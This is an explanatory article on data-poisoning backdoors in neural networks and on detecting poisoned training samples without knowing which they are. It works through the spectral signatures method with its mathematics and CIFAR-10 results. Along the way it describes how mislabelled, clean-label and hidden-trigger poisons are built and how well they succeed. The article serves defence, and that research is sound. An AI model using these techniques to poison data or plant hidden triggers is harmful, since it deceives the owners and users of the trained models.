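# Detecting and removing neural network backdoors when the poisoned training samples are unidentified

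## What is a backdoor, and what is hidden from the defender?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a neural network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding a small number of doctored samples to the training data so that the network learns the rule along with its intended task. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Attackers can also use poisoned data to plant backdoors in language models, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) addresses this threat.

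Research on backdoors began when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, asked what a dishonest contractor could do to a customer who outsources the training of a network. Their attacker has two goals, which still define a backdoor. The network must reach the accuracy the customer demands on held-out images, so that the customer doesn't reject it, and it must give a different answer from an honestly trained network on any input that carries the trigger. That answer is usually a class chosen by the attacker, called the target class.

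Gu and colleagues first tested a backdoor on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and an incorrect target digit. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits failed to produce the attacker's chosen answer. They then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it, and a backdoored traffic-sign network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

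The attacker in *BadNets* runs the training and may even set the network's weights by hand, but an attacker can plant a backdoor with less control. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which an attacker with no access to the model used 115 poisoned images to reach an attack success rate of 86.3% (the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class). Most work on detecting poison assumes this weaker attacker, who contributes data and leaves the training to the victim.

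### One grey pixel

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) gives a simple example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. The attacker takes 250 pictures of aeroplanes (the source class), changes one pixel near the bottom right of each picture to grey, labels them "bird" (the target class) and adds them to the training set. The grey pixel could pass for a bit of cloud. The victim then trains a ResNet, a common type of image network, in the normal way.

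The resulting network's clean accuracy, measured on the 10,000 ordinary test images, is 92.27%, against 92.67% for a network trained without the poisoned images. That difference is too small to raise suspicion. But when Tran and colleagues add the grey pixel to 1,000 test pictures of aeroplanes, the network classifies 74.2% of them as birds, while the cleanly trained network makes that mistake on 1.2%. With 500 poisoned images instead of 250, this attack success rate rises to 89.8% and clean accuracy is 92.32%. Tran and colleagues consider an attack successful at about 90%, so 250 images were too few in this case, but 250 images of horses with the trigger and the label "deer" gave a success rate of 99.3%.

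Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable, because researchers compute them over different images. Tran and colleagues count only triggered images from the source class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) counts images from every class except the target. The general formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), includes all test images, even those that already belong to the target class. On a balanced ten-class problem, a good network with no backdoor would score around 10% by that formula.

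### Kinds of attack

An image of an aeroplane labelled "bird" is *mislabelled* (or "dirty-label") poison. The wrong label helps the attacker because only the grey pixel explains it, so training pushes the network to use the pixel. But anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 or so worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, some of which had plainly wrong labels.

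*Clean-label* poisoning avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels alone. Simply stamping the trigger on ordinary bird images rarely works, because the network can recognise the bird without relying on the trigger. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, attack success passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. Turner and colleagues therefore made the bird harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method made small pixel changes computed to raise another network's error on the image, and another used a generative model to blend the image slightly towards a different class. With the pixel changes, 75 poisoned images were enough to pass 50% success for half the classes. To check their explanation, they compared the network's error on the poisoned images with and without the trigger. Throughout training, the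 error was low with the trigger and high without it.

In both kinds the trigger tends to work on more images than the attacker poisoned. Tang and colleagues poisoned 200 images from a single source class in a traffic-sign dataset. With the trigger added, the network classified 99.6% of that class as the target, but also 54.6% of images across all classes. An attacker who wants a *source-specific* trigger, one that works on the source class and little else, also adds cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. These train the network to respond to the trigger only on source-class images. Tang and colleagues call this attack TaCT. With attack images making up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%, the trigger caused 97% of source-class images and 12.1% of the others to be classified as the target. A defender who searches for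 one pattern that sends every image to the same class is likely to miss this kind of backdoor.

All of these attacks leave the trigger in the training data, where a careful inspector might notice it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training data. The attacker takes an image of the target class and a source-class image with the trigger pasted on, then searches for a third image that differs from the target-class image by less than 16 brightness levels out of 255 at every pixel, yet produces nearly the same activations inside the network as the triggered source image. To a person, this third image looks like an ordinary, correctly labelled member of the target class. When a victim fine-tunes a pretrained network on such images, the network's decision boundary shifts, and it classifies triggered source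 images as the target class. A trigger covering less than 2% of the picture cut accuracy from 98% to 40%.

The attack depends on the victim starting from a network whose internal activations the attacker can predict. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that this attack fails against networks trained from scratch, and introduces the first hidden-trigger attack that succeeds against them. The new attack adjusts the poisoned images so that training on them moves the network's weights in roughly the same direction as training on mislabelled images with a visible trigger.

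Besides pixels and patches, Abbasi and colleagues list other kinds of trigger: faint patterns blended over the whole picture, natural attributes such as glasses, and slight geometric warps.

### How much poison is 5%?

Papers report the amount of poisoned data as a poisoning rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. Tran and colleagues count the 250 aeroplanes as 5% because they measure them relative to the 5,000 genuine birds. The same aeroplanes are 0.5% relative to the dataset of 50,000 images, and they make up 4.8% of the images now labelled "bird", since the attacker added them to the genuine birds.

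The denominator of the poisoning rate can change even within one paper. Turner and colleagues report 75 poisoned images as 1.5% of the target class in their main experiments and as 0.15% of the whole dataset in an appendix. Saha and colleagues add 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones and report a rate of about 12.5%, which is the ratio of poisoned to clean images. Those 100 images make up 11.1% of the enlarged class and about 5.9% of the two-class training set.

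The gap can be much wider than this. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for mislabelled attacks as a share of the whole dataset, and uses 5% for some attacks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 images. That is 2,500 images in each dataset. If the attacker takes them from other classes and relabels them, they make up a third of the target class on CIFAR-10 and five-sixths of it on CIFAR-100. A method that looks for a few odd samples in a mostly clean class therefore faces a different problem on each dataset, even though the reported rate is 5% for both. For clean-label attacks, *SCR* also gives the share of the target class, which is 10% for both 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of CIFAR-100. Cover samples add another ambiguity, because *SCR* lists them separately while Tang and colleagues include them in a total of 2.1%.

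### What the defender knows

In the hardest version of the problem, the defender does not know whether the training data is poisoned, which samples are poisoned, which class the attacker is targeting, or what the trigger is. Yang and colleagues assume the defender knows none of this, nor the poisoning rate or the type of attack.

Even determining whether the training data contains any poison is hard in principle. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without some assumption about the structure of the clean data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. For example, if many of the bird photographs came from one agency and bore its watermark, the network might well learn to treat the watermark as a sign of a bird, with no attacker involved. Any detector therefore relies on an assumption about how poison differs from natural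 variation, most often that the two look different in the network's internal activations.

The defender may have the suspect training data, the trained model, control over the training, or a clean reference set, which is a small collection of samples known to be unpoisoned. Researchers assume very different combinations of these. Tang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both give the defender a clean reference set. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) does not, and *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) gives the defender no data at all.

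| Setting | Suspect training data | Model | Clean reference set | Defender's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Defender trains it | 30 samples per class by default | Find the poisoned samples |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Finished model, activations visible | 1% to 10% of the training set's size | Decide whether the model is infected, and in which classes |
| *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* | Yes | Defender trains it | None | Train a model that ignores the trigger |
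| *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* | No | Finished model; defender can query its final part but not read the weights there | None | Decide whether the model is infected, and in which class |

A defender who already has some triggered examples has a much easier task. In *SAGE* (2026), for instance, the defender has a small set of samples independently verified as clean or poisoned, and can use both kinds to judge the rest. With two labelled groups, a defender can measure how they differ inside the network. Without them, the defender has only an unsorted dataset that may contain no poison at all, and good results in the easier case are weak evidence that a method will work in this one.

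### Representations as points in space

When a network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The list from a chosen layer is the image's *representation*. Tang and colleagues use the layer just before the last, and Tran and colleagues use one slightly earlier. The list typically has hundreds or thousands of entries, so each image can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

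To keep the example simple, suppose the representation has only two numbers. We can then plot every training image labelled "bird" as a dot, with the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Suppose the dots form a long, narrow cloud that rises to the right at 45 degrees.

The *mean*, m, is the average of all the dots and marks the centre of the cloud. The variance of the first number is the dots' average squared horizontal distance from the centre, and the variance of the second is their average squared vertical distance. Let both be 5. The *covariance* of the two numbers is the average product of a dot's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre. Here it is positive, say 4, because dots to the right of the centre mostly lie above it too. The covariance matrix C has 5 and 5 on the diagonal and 4 in the other two places. In general, for n representations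 r, C is the average of (r − m)(r − m)ᵀ.

For any arrow v of length one, the variance of the cloud along v is vᵀCv. This is 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 at right angles to it, across the narrow side of the cloud. These two directions are the *eigenvectors* of C, which satisfy Cv = λv. Multiplying such an arrow by C stretches it by a factor λ without turning it, and λ is the variance along it. The eigenvector with the largest λ, here the rising diagonal, is the first *principal direction*.

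*Projection* keeps the part of a point that lies along chosen directions and discards the rest. For a dot 3 units to the right of the centre and 1 unit above it, the projection onto the rising diagonal is 2 units to the right and 2 up, and the discarded part is a step of 1 to the right and 1 down. The number v · (r − m), about 2.8 for this dot, measures how far along the diagonal the dot lies, and a detector can use such a number as a score. A line through the centre is the simplest *subspace*. In a space of 500 dimensions, a subspace might have 20 directions. If these are at right angles to one another, the projection onto the subspace is the sum of the parts along each direction.

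The poisoned images, aeroplanes with the grey pixel, form a small clump among the dots labelled "bird". If the clump lies far out along the rising diagonal, projecting the dots onto the principal direction separates it from the genuine birds. If it lies off the narrow side of the cloud, that projection puts it in the middle of the genuine birds, and only projecting onto the other direction reveals it. The defender can't tell which dots are poisoned, so has to compute the mean and covariance from all of them.

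## Why would poisoned samples look different inside the network, and must they?

A backdoored network classifies a photograph of a bird as "bird" because of features such as a beak and feathers, but it classifies an aeroplane with the grey pixel as "bird" because of the pixel. Many detectors look for traces of this difference in the network's representations.

The difference should grow from layer to layer. In the raw image the trigger is one pixel out of 1,024, and its effect is tiny compared with the ordinary variation among photographs. But that pixel predicts the label almost perfectly, so training favours weights that make later layers respond to it more strongly. Tran and colleagues offer this as an intuition and tested it on 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones that shared a label. They scored each image by its position along the first principal direction, once using the raw pixels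 and once using activations from a learned layer. The two groups' scores overlapped for the pixels and separated clearly for the activations. Their detection method also failed when they ran it on the pixels, even without the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger during training.

Some measurements of a learned layer don't reveal the poison. When Tran and colleagues compared the lengths of the representation vectors, the poisoned and clean samples overlapped substantially, and a randomly chosen direction didn't separate them either. Their figures suggest why length is a poor guide. Adding the triggered aeroplanes to the birds moved the mean representation by 6.2 units, but almost at right angles to the original mean, so its length only changed from 78.75 to 78.86.

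*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two informal explanations for the separation. The first, close to the intuition above, is that the network must represent the trigger strongly enough to outweigh everything in the image that looks like an aeroplane. The second is that the network in effect learns two unrelated tasks, recognising birds and spotting the trigger, and nothing in training pushes it to represent the two groups alike. Both fit mislabelled poison best, because a poisoned bird in a clean-label attack still has some of its feathers showing, so the network can use the feathers and the trigger together. Neither explanation makes separation inevitable, and Qi and colleagues used them to design attacks that reduce it.

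### Distant means, separate clusters or different subspaces

*Latent separability* is the assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the same label have measurably different representations. This assumption can mean at least three things, and a detector that relies on one may fail when only another holds.

The most demanding assumption is that the means of the clean and poisoned samples are far apart compared with the spread within each group, so a plot shows two compact clusters with clear space between them. The method of Tran and colleagues relies on this.

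A weaker version is that the groups form separate clusters. The gap may then be small compared with the overall spread, as when a clump of poisoned samples sits just off the narrow side of a long cloud of bird samples. Qi and colleagues define latent separability as poisoned and clean samples forming separate clusters in the target class, while each of the other classes forms a single cluster. They found this pattern in plots of the target class for a range of attacks on CIFAR-10, including TaCT, the attack with cover samples, which other researchers had credited with making the groups overlap. The plots were made with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort distances.

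The weakest version is that the groups lie near different subspaces. Suppose the clean dots lie along a plot's rising diagonal and the poisoned dots along its falling diagonal, forming an X. The two means coincide where the lines cross, and there is no gap for a clustering method to find. A dot's distance from the rising diagonal still helps tell the groups apart, because it is near zero for clean dots and large for poisoned dots away from the crossing. This version allows the most overlap, but the others don't imply it, because two distant clumps can lie on the same line and so share a subspace.

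Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue for this third version in *PiDAn*. They start from the idea that a trained network gradually flattens the set of points belonging to each class. To measure flatness, they compute two distances between every pair of images, the straight-line distance and the length of the shortest route that hops between neighbouring data points. On a flat sheet the two roughly agree, but on a rolled-up sheet the hopping route is longer because it has to follow the curve. Their metric is one minus a measure of agreement between the two sets of distances, so zero means perfectly flat.

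They first applied the metric to a traffic-sign network with no backdoor:

| Layer | Stop signs | Speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.2219 | 0.3278 |
| Intermediate | 0.1551 | 0.2499 |
| Last | 0.0411 | 0.0831 |

Wang and colleagues then took three pairs of clean and poisoned groups from the last layer of backdoored networks. Each group was again nearly flat, with values between 0.078 and 0.110. To measure how well the groups separated, they used the true labels to train a support vector machine, which finds the best flat boundary between two sets of points. It classified only 68%, 71% and 77% of the samples correctly. A defender without the labels is unlikely to find a flat boundary that does better, so any method that needs the two groups to have distant means looks unpromising here.

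These accuracies are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a trivial rule, such as calling every image clean. If a class held twice as many clean images as poisoned ones, that rule would be right 67% of the time. The metric also doesn't show that the two groups lie in different subspaces, because it measures how flat each group is by itself, and two flat groups can lie in the same subspace. Measuring the angle between the subspaces would test this directly. The evidence that they differ is indirect. The network uses different features for the two groups, and a detector that assumes different subspaces works in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

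### Trigger directions in vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of what a trigger does to a representation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the network bases its answer on that token.

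Karayalçin and colleagues added the backdoor trigger to a copy of each image in a set of clean training images. At every layer, they subtracted the original's activations from the copy's and averaged the differences over all the images, which gave one vector per layer. Any two sets of images have some average difference, so finding such a vector is little evidence that it controls the backdoor. To test whether it does, they added it to the activations of clean test images, to see whether the network would behave as if the trigger were present, and subtracted it from those of triggered images, to see whether the network would classify them correctly.

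They report results for 33 networks in which the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. For each network they chose one layer at which to intervene:

| Intervention | Clean images sent to the target class | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the real trigger in the triggered images | – | 2.1% |
| Vector added or subtracted in all tokens | 93.7% | 53.8% |
| Vector added or subtracted in the class token only | 67.6% | 21.3% |

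Adding a single fixed vector to all the tokens reproduced most of the effect of the real trigger, which sent 97.7% of images to the target class. Subtracting the vector worked less well, leaving almost half of the triggered images misclassified. Removing the vector's direction from the network's weights disabled most of the backdoors. These results suggest that a trigger acts largely along one direction.

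Where that direction appears depends on the trigger. Adding the vector to all tokens worked from the earliest layers for patches in a fixed position, but was less effective in those layers for triggers that vary with the image, such as slight warps. In the class token, the trigger's effect usually emerged abruptly over two or three layers, and it emerged earlier for faint triggers spread across the image than for patches. A defender who examines the class token too early in the network could therefore miss a patch.

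The experiment is much easier than a defender's task. Karayalçin and colleagues knew the trigger, and every attack they studied used mislabelled poison. They also compared each image with a triggered copy of itself, so the trigger was the only difference. A defender looking at the "bird" class has triggered aeroplanes and unrelated birds, and the average difference between those includes everything that distinguishes aeroplanes from birds. The experiment also doesn't measure how far the trigger shifts a representation relative to the natural spread of the class, which determines whether the shift stands out. It shows that a trigger direction exists in these networks, but a defender still has to find it without knowing which samples are poisoned.

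### When a natural feature looks like a trigger

Even a perfect separation of one class into two groups would not prove that either group was poisoned. One group might simply share a natural feature, which Khaddaj and colleagues argue can be impossible to tell from a backdoor. Their argument has four premises:

1. A trigger is a feature like any other. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears. Whether it contains a particular grey pixel is also such a property.
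2. Classical methods for finding contaminated data get their guarantees from knowledge of the clean data, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.
3. An attacker can use a trigger that might plausibly occur anyway. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to images of other things then pushed the trained network towards the answer "cat".
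4. Honest datasets already contain features that work as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet network answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to answer "deer".

The same dataset could therefore have come from an attacker or from honest collection, and a procedure that uses only the dataset cannot determine which.

Suppose 250 of the 5,000 bird photographs show a red feeder. One contributor may have taken them all in the same garden, or an attacker may have edited the feeder into 250 ordinary photographs and kept the label "bird". If the editing is good enough, the two datasets can match pixel for pixel. Training on them with the same random settings then produces the same network, with the same representations, covariance matrix and clusters. A detector that flags the feeder photographs therefore catches the attack if there was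 one, but discards 250 genuine photographs if there wasn't. A detector that accepts them misses any attack. Whether or not there was an attack, a network trained on these photographs may call an aeroplane a bird if someone adds a red feeder to the picture.

The example is clearest when the labels are correct. If the aeroplanes are labelled "bird", the wrong label is another clue. But unpoisoned datasets also contain labelling errors, so a defender who uses this clue assumes something about how those errors occur, for example that they don't all share a grey pixel.

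Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than a theorem. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on any single detector that must decide whether a dataset contains poison, whatever the clean data looks like and whatever the attacker does. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, any such detector has a worst-case error rate of 50%, no better than tossing a coin, even if it knows the exact probability distribution of the clean data.

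For a finite number of possible inputs, |X|, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. When |X| is large, this is roughly

√(β |X| log(1/(2α))),

where α is the error rate the defender will accept and β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so |X| is 256 to the power 3,072. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the defender would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images. The corresponding minimum for Iris, a very small table of flower measurements, is about 10 samples.

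These enormous numbers come from a worst case that includes data unlike any real photographs and attacks that people may never attempt. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can succeed in specific settings. For image data, their theorem rules out only a detector that works without any assumption about the data or the attack.

Natural triggers also occur in practice. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes small patches that act as triggers in downloaded networks trained without poison, and finds natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) gives a method for finding everyday objects that can work as triggers without image editing. In one collection, jeans appear alongside skateboards, guitars and motorcycles often enough to serve as a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall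 and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and concludes that they make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one.

Natural features can cause false alarms even when they are too weak to serve as triggers. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) examines a test that multiplies an image's pixel values by a constant and flags the image if the network's prediction stays the same. Some clean images scored as highly as poisoned ones because scaling left a spurious pattern that the network associated with their class. Yet stamping that pattern onto images of other objects didn't change the network's predictions.

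Poison can be even harder to isolate if no individual sample contains anything unusual. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attack on image-generating models that changes how often two features appear together without changing how often each one appears. The bias is spread over many samples, and the paper argues that the activations these samples produce would probably resemble those produced by ordinary associations.

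### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one connected to what the attacker needs. They assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset, where strength means how much one more training example with the feature changes the network's output on other examples that have it. Formally, let g(k) be the average output on such examples when exactly k others with the same feature are in the training set. By output they mean the classification margin, which measures how firmly the network favours the given label. The strength at k is then

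s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The argument for the assumption is that an effective attack must make g rise a long way. The trigger should do nothing when training includes no poisoned samples, so g(0) is low, and the attack should work when training includes all of them, so g is high there. Somewhere in between, g must rise steeply. If another feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature first.

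Measuring strength directly would require knowing which samples have the feature. Khaddaj and colleagues get round this by training 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the dataset. For every sample z, they fit a list of weights that predicts the output on z from which other samples were in the training half. A large weight means that including a particular sample raises the output on z. The strength of a feature shared by a group A is then approximately the average, over all z in A, of

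(mean weight on z from samples in A) − (mean weight on z from samples outside A).

Poisoned samples reinforce one another because they teach the network the same trigger, so the detector searches for the group with the highest value. Checking every group is infeasible, so the search starts from a random group of a chosen size and swaps samples in and out as long as the value improves. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several sizes, and the samples that appear most often in the resulting groups get the highest scores. The defender removes the top-scoring 10% of the dataset and trains again.

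Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector on four mislabelled and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Across the attacks, a random poisoned sample had a 74% to 96% chance of scoring higher than a random clean one. Without a defence, the networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of test images with the trigger. Removing high-scoring samples and retraining raised this to between 83% and 85% for every attack, about the same as for ordinary images. The defence lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points and required training 100,000 networks.

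The assumption failed at first in one of the eight cases, a mislabelled attack with a large amount of poison. Even half of the dataset contained enough poisoned samples for the network to learn the backdoor fully, so adding another made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50% fixed this, though for this attack the researchers also removed 20% of the dataset instead of 10%. But they diagnosed the failure by checking outputs on samples they knew to be poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do. According to the argument for the assumption, the backdoor's effect must rise steeply at some number of poisoned samples, but the defender has to choose a subset size without knowing that number.

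### What this means for a detector

Khaddaj and colleagues trace other defences back to assumptions of their own, each with a case that breaks it:

| Assumption | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in the representations | An attack designed to blend the two groups |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | A natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
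| Poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | Some clean-label attacks |
| Features shared by more samples than the attacker can poison are enough for good accuracy | Data in which rare features matter |

A detector can therefore show that a group of samples fits its assumption about poison, but not that an attacker put them there, so its behaviour on clean datasets matters as much as its success against attacks. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all papers on defences report results only for backdoored models, not false-alarm rates on clean ones. The detector of Khaddaj and colleagues removes a tenth of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned, and on clean data the samples with the strongest natural feature should score highest. Their example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, for which each extra photograph improves accuracy quickly. Deleting those photographs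 would make the network worse at recognising the breed without removing any backdoor.

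## Can a single direction expose the poison?

Tran and colleagues look for poison in the covariance of the whole mixed class, where it can leave a trace they call a *spectral signature*. A group of samples that lies far from the rest stretches the class along the line joining the two groups. If the stretch is large enough, that line becomes the first principal direction, and positions along it separate the groups.

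### The procedure

1. Train a network on the full dataset, poison included.
2. Take every training sample with a given label and record its representation r in a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the mean m of those representations from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is the first principal direction of the class, because the covariance matrix is MᵀM divided by the number of samples.
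5. Give each sample the score (v · (r − m))². Squaring makes the score high on either side of the mean, since the defender can't know on which side the poison lies.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
7. Once every label has gone through steps 2 to 6, train a new network from random weights on the remaining data.

The defender doesn't know which class is the target, so the procedure removes images from every class. A defender who assumes at most 250 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total.

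The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how to estimate quantities such as a mean when an adversary has corrupted part of the data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter that finds a direction in which the data spread too widely, discards the points too far out along it, and repeats. Tran and colleagues make a single pass and always discard a fixed number of points. Their version is simpler, but it discards points without checking whether a class looks clean.

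### Why poison stretches the class

Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let Δ be the gap between the two means, μ_clean − μ_poison. The mean of the whole class lies on the line between them, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. Measured from the class mean, the average of (r − m)(r − m)ᵀ is therefore

- Σ_clean + ε²ΔΔᵀ for the clean samples,
- Σ_poison + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ for the poisoned samples,

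where Σ_clean and Σ_poison are the covariance matrices of the two groups around their own means. Weighting each line by its group's share of the class gives the covariance of the mixture:

C = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the spread within the groups. The third arises only because the group means differ, by Δ. Along a unit vector v, it adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)², which is largest when v is parallel to Δ and zero when v is perpendicular to Δ.

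Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, a tenth of the class is poisoned, and the means are 5 units apart. The third term adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 2.25 along the gap, so the variance is 3.25 in that direction and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. The first principal direction therefore lies along the gap. In that direction, the clean samples are centred 0.5 units from the class mean, and the poisoned ones are centred 4.5 units away on the other side. A group's average score is its variance plus the square of that distance, which gives 1.25 for clean samples and 21.25 for poisoned ones. If both groups follow bell curves, removing the top-scoring 15% of the class removes about 99% of the poisoned samples and just under 6% of the clean ones.

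### How large must the gap be?

Suppose neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that if the squared gap is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the score has fewer than a fraction ε of the clean samples above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples below it.

| Poisoned share of the class, ε | Squared gap required | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60σ² | 7.7σ |
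| 0.05 | 120σ² | 11.0σ |
| 0.01 | 600σ² | 24.5σ |

Rarer poison needs a wider gap because fewer samples have to produce the same increase in variance. At the required gap, the third term always adds close to 6σ².

The proof first compares variances. The variance along the first principal direction v is at least the variance along the gap, and ordinary spread accounts for at most σ² of the variance along v. The rest must come from the third term, so v must lie within about 35 degrees of the gap. The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for data of any shape: along a given direction, at most a fraction σ²/t² of a group lies further than t from its mean. With the means far enough apart along v, few samples from either group fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

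The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the worked example, the method succeeds with a gap of 5σ, although the condition requires 7.7σ. The condition relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for far more outliers than a bell curve has, and Tran and colleagues describe their constants as "somewhat arbitrary".

The worked example does leave out one difficulty, which is that the defender has to estimate v from a limited number of samples. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, who use the same kind of network as Tran and colleagues, give the size of its CIFAR-10 representations as 4,096 numbers, with 5,000 clean samples per class. With so many dimensions and so few samples, chance alone makes some directions look stretched. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives a formula for when a real stretch stands out from these accidental ones. If the ordinary variance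 is σ² in every direction and one direction has an extra variance β, the top sample direction carries information about it only when the number of samples exceeds

dσ⁴/β²,

where d is the number of dimensions. In the worked example β is 2.25, so about 810 samples are enough for v to start leaning towards the gap. If the poisoned share falls to 1% and the gap stays at 5, β falls to about 0.25 and the minimum rises to about 67,000 samples. A class of 5,000 would then give a first principal direction unrelated to the poison.

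By the same formula, the smallest gap that leaves any trace in a class of 5,000 is about 3.2σ when ε is 0.1, 4.4σ when it is 0.05 and 9.6σ when it is 0.01. These are roughly 40% of the gaps in the table. Sorting the samples well requires a larger gap, since a faint trace isn't enough. The figures also assume equal variance in every direction, which real representations don't have.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

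Tran and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet with eight pairs of source and target classes, four chosen by hand and four at random. The trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L, usually with a random position and colour. They added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the 5,000 genuine images in the target class, ran one round of removal and retrained. Tran and colleagues report these results, among others:

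| Source and target | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same error in a cleanly trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Aeroplane, "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Automobile, "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Automobile, "cat" | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
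| Ship, "frog" | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse, "deer" | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The retrained networks in these rows had clean accuracies between 92.2% and 92.7%, so discarding some genuine images barely reduced accuracy. In the first row, the method missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but these were too few to reinstall the backdoor. Most of the missed images came from the weaker attacks. When the network had learned the trigger almost perfectly, the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, which fits the idea that training amplifies the trigger's effect on the representation. A second type of image network, VGG, gave similar results with 500 poisoned images.

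Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last residual unit of the network because the method removed the most poisoned images there, on average. This choice favours the method, since they could make that comparison only by knowing which images were poisoned. It may not matter much, because they also say that the method removed the backdoor at many of the later layers.

The singular values of M show the stretch. Each one measures the spread along one principal direction, and its square divided by the number of samples is the variance along that direction. The three largest are 1,194, 1,116 and 968 for the genuine birds alone, and 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130 with the triggered aeroplanes included. The second and third values in the mixed class are close to the first and second in the clean one, as though the poison had added a new top direction and pushed the others down. The same pattern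 appears in the "cat" class, where the top value rises from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second, 1,031, is close to the old first.

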